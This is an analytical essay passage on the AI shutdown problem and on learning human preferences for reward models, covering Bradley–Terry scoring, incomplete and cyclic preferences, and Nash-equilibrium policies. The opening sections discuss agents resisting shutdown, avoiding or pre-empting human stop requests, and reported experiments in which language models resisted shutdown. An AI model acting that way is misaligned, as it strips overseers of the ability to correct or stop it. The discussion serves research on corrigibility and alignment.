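Thorstad questions whether the theorems show that shutdown is a serious problem. When he tells his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog obeys, although it would rather eat it. The dog's preference without an instruction differs from its preference once he has given one. Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes only preferences without an instruction, because nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down.

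He adds an earlier stage at which a human may make a request, which could change the agent's behaviour in two ways. First, the request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, causing a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, continuing is worth about 9. If the request raises that estimate to 5%, continuing is worth −40.5, and the agent shuts down. An agent needs only an ordinary utility function to behave this way. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similar proposal, in which a robot that is unsure what people want treats their instructions as evidence.

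Second, the agent may care about respecting people's wishes. It would then distinguish a history in which it resisted a request from an otherwise identical one in which it complied, so Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation would fail. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by making the value of shutting down depend on the instruction, but Thorstad sees no need for an infinite gap in value.

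Thornley's doubts about trained aversions apply here too, since respect for people's wishes might be too weak or too narrow. Thorstad replies that designers need to train a special aversion to tampering only if agents are otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He argues that an agent that doesn't always do what people want may still care enough to avoid such behaviour, just as his dog sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him. He also gives little weight to experiments in which language models resisted shutdown, partly because clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in later tests of three leading models.

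This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorems as evidence that catastrophe is likely. Thorstad limits his discussion to shutdowns that would prevent an existential catastrophe, and he doesn't object if an agent encourages people to request such a shutdown. Thornley asks what could assure designers that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone even if its goals turn out to be wrong.

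Obeying requests isn't enough to solve the shutdown problem, because an agent may avoid receiving them. A dog that always drops things on command may learn to eat them behind a bush, where nobody will give the command. An agent that wants what people want has a reason not to avoid requests, because it would lose the information they provide. But if the agent's goals are wrong, it may learn from a request only that people are about to interfere, which gives it a reason to act before they ask.

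## Learning incomplete and cyclic preferences from human comparisons

An agent meant to share people's preferences must first learn them. Developers of language models usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

### One score per answer

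Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, a person picks A over B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model, in which each answer's quality is uncertain and A is preferred whenever its quality turns out higher than B's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the formula deliberately minimal and notes that using it doesn't require believing that human values are single numbers.

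This is still a strong assumption. If people pick A over B three times out of four, and B over C three times out of four, it implies that they pick A over C nine times out of ten, because the odds multiply. It also rules out cycles and makes every pair of answers comparable.

A Bradley–Terry score measures how reliably people choose one answer over another. It is also not a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because nobody has asked people to choose between gambles. Almost everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so the gap in score is large, but few people would risk a false answer to avoid the mistake. Reinforcement learning still averages the scores. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) show that a system with a higher average score can be less likely to be preferred, even when the formula fits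 people's choices perfectly. Suppose one system's answers score 9 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3.6, while another system's answers always score 3. People will prefer the second system's answer about 57% of the time.

Pooling many people's choices can hide which answer is better on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are at least two types of user, no method can learn which answer has the higher average reward without information about who made each choice. Suppose answer A's reward is 2 higher than B's for 70% of users and 6 lower for the rest. A's average reward is 0.4 lower, but users pick A 62% of the time. The data would be the same if A's reward were 0.48 higher for every user.

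### What a forced choice hides

Patricia can't rank an artist's life against a banker's, but she has to pick one if a form offers only those two options. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the weights a person in her position puts on her utility functions vary from one choice to the next. Suppose the weight $w$ on her first function averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. As before, art is A = (3, 1), banking is B = (1, 3) and the better-paid artist's life is A⁺ = (3.1, 1.1). She picks A over B when $w$ is above 0.5, which is half the time, and A⁺ over B when $w$ is above 0.475, which is about 60% of the time. She always picks A⁺ over A.

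In general, if the weight varies only a little,

$$P(X \succ Y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar u(X) - \bar u(Y)}{\tau\,\lvert \Delta_1 - \Delta_2 \rvert}\right).$$

Here $\bar u$ is her utility at the average weight, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the weight, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are X's value minus Y's on the first and second functions, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Her choices are most erratic when the functions disagree strongly.

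Anyone who saw only the choices between A and B would think her indifferent. A small improvement separates the cases, because if A and B were tied, A⁺ would beat B as reliably as it beats A. But a single score per answer can't record the difference. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give these probabilities:

| Choice | Patricia | Bradley–Terry fit |
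|---|---|---|
| A⁺ over A | 100% | 85% |
| A⁺ over B | 60% | 75% |
| B over A | 50% | 65% |

The model concludes that she prefers banking to art, because A's constant losses to A⁺ drag its score down.

A limited ability to tell options apart can produce a similar pattern, as with the coffee drinker. A tired annotator with a single utility function might misjudge the value of a long answer by more than the improvement is worth, yet easily spot the one word that differs between two versions of the same answer. More time would help this annotator, though not Patricia. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this limited ability from true incomparability.

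### When a robot should ask

The difference matters to Benavoli and colleagues because it could affect whether a robot accepts supervision. They model learning from people as a signalling game, in which one player knows something that the other has to infer from a message. The human knows her utility function, and her message is a list of choices that the robot uses to work out how probable different utility functions are. The robot can then carry out a new plan, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is the human's utility.

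Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her, compared with doing nothing. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring is worth 5 if she always judges correctly, because she will block the bad plan. If she judges wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 3.4, which is still better than acting. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 2, it expects deferring to be worth only 1.6 at the same error rate, so it acts without asking.

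Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that deferring is always optimal if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal if the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only their best estimate of the utility function never deferred, whereas robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

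Forcing Patricia to choose makes her appear to make mistakes. If her weight on freedom averages 0.6, art scores 2.2 and banking 1.8, so the robot treats every choice of banking as an error. If it is also certain of those scores, it will choose for her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of collecting preference data is "flawed from the start", and that people should be able to say that two options are incomparable. The robot would then keep several utility functions for her. In this version of the game, no other action is better than deferring to a rational human on all of those functions.

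This guarantee is weaker than the original one. Several actions can be undominated at once, so the robot may also be free to act alone. Patricia's apparent mistakes aren't enough to make the robot ignore her, because it must also be certain about her utilities. A better reason to let people decline to choose is that a forced choice records a preference they don't have.

### Ties, refusals and separate scores

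Some statistical models do allow for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a ranking that counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. In a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, two answers whose scores differ by $\Delta$ tie with probability

$$\sigma(\Delta + \eta) - \sigma(\Delta - \eta),$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold below which a judge can't tell the answers apart. If $\eta = 0.5$, the probability is 24% for equal scores and 11% for scores that differ by 2. Davidson's 1970 model makes ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' merits, and there too they become more likely as the scores get closer.

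A threshold alone can't reproduce Patricia's gaps. She prefers A⁺ to A and the better-paid banker's life B⁺ to B, but can't rank A⁺ against B or B⁺ against A. If a score has to rise by more than $\eta$ before she notices, then

$$[r(A^+) - r(B)] + [r(B^+) - r(A)] = [r(A^+) - r(A)] + [r(B^+) - r(B)] > 2\eta.$$

At least one of the two gaps on the left must exceed $\eta$, so the model predicts a preference where she has none.

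Human comparison data rarely record gaps in preferences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a tie model to reward learning, but acknowledges that it had no human-annotated ties. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains on graded labels such as "significantly better" and "slightly better". Its middle label covers both answers that are about equal and answers the annotator is unsure how to rank. A separate "can't compare" label would be an easy improvement.

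*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a system that should decline to answer a legal question when the documents it has been given don't contain the answer. When the documents do contain it, the researchers compare two responses by whether they attempt an answer, then by faithfulness to the documents, then by correctness, then by completeness. The first criterion on which the responses differ decides which is better. This is a lexicographic order, so two responses can tie but are never incomparable. The researchers discarded the 2,380 ties among their 3,600 comparisons and kept the other 1,220, so the reward model never learned which responses should score the same.

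*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) accepts partial orders as feedback but fits a single reward function to them. Like Aumann's one-way utility, this function can match every stated preference and still rank pairs that people left unranked.

To preserve the gaps in an incomplete ordering, a system has to learn several scores and keep them separate. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that some reward models score several qualities but then add them up, which brings back a single ranking. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) instead drops completeness and uses a utility set. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a simple baseline for learning separate scores, fitting Davidson's model once for each feature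 of a text.

In a small simulation, Benavoli and colleagues trained a learner on 100 choices among 60 options, made by a simulated person who could keep both options when her two utility functions disagreed. The learner recovered how each function orders the options, but not the sizes of the gaps between their utilities. The orderings are enough to predict which options she can't rank, but not which gambles she would accept, because a gamble's average utility depends on those gaps. The learner was also given the number of functions in advance, which nobody knows for a real person.

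### Three answers in a circle

Comparisons can also form cycles, and *REBEL* (2024) gives two reasons. The data may combine judgments from groups that disagree, or people may judge different pairs on different features, as in Temkin's car example.

The simplest cyclic model places answers on a circle and scores each pair by the sine of the angle between them:

$$s(X \succ Y) = \sin(\theta_X - \theta_Y), \qquad P(X \succ Y) = \sigma\big(s(X \succ Y)\big).$$

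If A is at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°, then A is 120° ahead of B, B is 120° ahead of C, and C, which is also at 360°, is 120° ahead of A. Each therefore beats the next with a score of $\sin 120° \approx 0.87$ and a probability of about 0.70. Single scores can't represent this cycle, because the three gaps $r(A) - r(B)$, $r(B) - r(C)$ and $r(C) - r(A)$ always add up to 0, and here they would have to add up to 2.6. Their best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

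Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, turn this idea into a general preference model. It gives each answer one or more pairs of coordinates $(a, b)$ and scores two answers by

$$s(X \succ Y) = \sum_l \lambda_l\,(a_{X,l}\, b_{Y,l} - b_{X,l}\, a_{Y,l}),$$

where the weights $\lambda_l$ depend on the prompt. With one pair of coordinates and a weight of 1, setting $a = \sin\theta$ and $b = \cos\theta$ gives the circle, and setting $a = r$ and $b = 1$ gives Bradley–Terry. With enough pairs of coordinates, the model can match any table of pairwise scores. It processes each answer only once. A model that reads two answers together would need 4,950 runs to compare 100 answers with one another.

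On four constructed cyclic data sets, Bradley–Terry models predicted 50.0% to 62.9% of choices correctly, while the new model predicted 100%. Any single ranking gets at least one of the three pairs in a three-way cycle wrong, so it can't do better than 67%. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't measure how often real preferences are cyclic.

The new model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. With a language model of 2 billion parameters, the average score rose from 74.85% to 82.29%, but with one of 8 billion it rose only from 90.56% to 91.90%. These are the best results from four sizes of embedding (the list of coordinates). A single pair of answers can't form a cycle, so the gain probably comes from the model's extra flexibility.

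Zhang and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter preference models to train a language model, and GPT-4-turbo compared the language model's answers with its own. After three rounds of their training method, the language model won 41.5% of comparisons when trained with the new preference model and 38.6% with Bradley–Terry. But training with the new model also produced much longer answers, averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. After a correction for length, its win rate was slightly lower, at 39.0% against 40.4%. A bias toward long answers in GPT-4-turbo's judgments could therefore explain the apparent gain. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the scores from each pair of coordinates separately and adjusts their weights during training to discourage the language model from exploiting flaws in the preference model.

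### A mixture instead of a best answer

If every answer loses to some other answer, there is no best one to train towards. Munos and colleagues therefore look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. When both sides use it, neither can do better by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. If one answer beats all the others, this policy always gives that answer.

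In the circle, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against A, for example, it wins 50% of the time when it also gives A, 30% when it gives B and 70% when it gives C, for an average of 50%. Every other policy loses to at least one answer more than half the time. A policy that always gives A, for instance, loses to C 70% of the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures better reflect people's diversity. In a version of their example, 30% of people prefer the second of three answers to the first, 35% prefer the first to the third, and 35% prefer the third to the second. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. A reward model scores the first answer slightly higher than the rest, so a system trained on it always gives that answer. The equilibrium gives the first, second and third answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. If the first group grows to 36% and the others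 shrink to 32% each, the reward-trained system switches to always giving the second answer, while the equilibrium moves only to 32%, 32% and 36%.

This makes the system less sensitive to small changes in the population, but each user still gets a random answer, which may be the one her group likes less. If the system could tell which group she belonged to, it could give her the answer that group prefers.

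The right mixture also depends on how the designer measures a win. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues' rule, which uses these probabilities, picks C two thirds of the time. Zhang and colleagues' rule uses the logarithm of the odds instead and picks C 73% of the time.

Allowing cycles also makes these preferences violate independence. In the circle, A beats B 70% of the time, but a coin flip between A and C beats a coin flip between B and C only 45% of the time, because A can now lose to C and C can lose to B. All policies remain comparable, and continuity still holds, because the chance of beating a fixed rival changes smoothly with the mixture.

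The system also has to stick to whatever its random draw produces, even when it has drawn A and would do better to switch to C. This doesn't matter for a chatbot that answers once, but an agent that could keep swapping options would be open to a money pump.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score, because training can cycle through successive versions of a policy without converging. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the average of all the versions produced in training, and storing every version of a large language model is impractical. The last version produced by Munos and colleagues' method does converge, but they prove this only for policies stored as tables, and for an equilibrium that includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) is also designed to make the last version converge. *Proximal Point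 Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the last version converges with high probability for policies controlled by adjustable parameters, as in a neural network, and tests a practical variant on language models.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposed deliberately filling the gaps in a person's preferences. He starts with partial preferences, in which a person compares situations that differ in a few respects and takes everything else for granted. For example, someone might imagine being less lonely and find that better than her present life. His method puts these preferences on a common scale, weights them and combines them into one utility function. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to care less about status, can change the weights.

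Putting Patricia's two functions on a common scale requires an arbitrary choice. Suppose a designer scales each function so that the best and worst lives Patricia has considered are 1 apart, then adds the two with equal weight. If she has considered only art and banking, both functions have a range of 2 and the two lives tie. If she also imagines becoming a famous artist, at (9, 1), the range of the first function grows to 8. Banking then scores $1/8 + 3/2 = 1.625$ and an ordinary artist's life scores $3/8 + 1/2 = 0.875$, so banking ranks higher although neither life has changed.

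The designer also has to decide what sets the weights, such as how strongly Patricia feels or how often a thought occurs to her, and which of her passing thoughts count as preferences. Armstrong accepted that people's preferences don't determine a unique utility function, and aimed for an adequate one. But a weight hidden in a scaling rule is harder to notice and dispute than one the designer has to state.

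Choices alone don't show what someone is trying to do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a learner that favours simpler explanations can't rule out that a person is acting to frustrate her own preferences. To infer preferences from behaviour, the learner has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

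### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the foundation, whatever shape their order takes. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. One person may prefer an answer because it is honest and another because it flatters her, but a comparison records the same choice for both. Preferences also change over time and with context, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which ones are acceptable. The Bradley–Terry model treats departures from a person's ranking as random noise. But people err systematically, for example by giving losses more weight than gains, and more data of the same kind won't correct such errors.

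They list partial orders and utilities with several dimensions among the better ways to describe people, and they accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For broader systems, they want developers to replace individual preferences with the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant, and to have everyone affected negotiate those standards.

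Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this challenge but mostly set it aside, saying that they don't fully endorse utilitarianism and that a philosophical analysis is beyond their scope. They do answer a different objection, that an AI system may know too little to learn with precise probabilities and should use sets of probabilities instead. They think the real mistake is assuming that a single precise utility function can describe a person. Their simulation with two utility functions shows that a learner can use precise probabilities to learn that someone's preferences are incomplete.

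Defenders of preference learning can also reply that a role's standards still have to produce choices. A good legal assistant must sometimes trade completeness against caution, and someone has to decide how. A preference order can encode such a standard. The legal reward model, for example, rewards declining to answer an unanswerable question even if users would like a confident guess.

This reply works for the cases the designers foresaw. But their rule sorts questions into answerable and unanswerable, so it doesn't cover a document that answers half the question. A lawyer who knows why unsupported answers are dangerous could work out what to do in that case, but the scores from a reward model trained only on the resulting order would be guesses.
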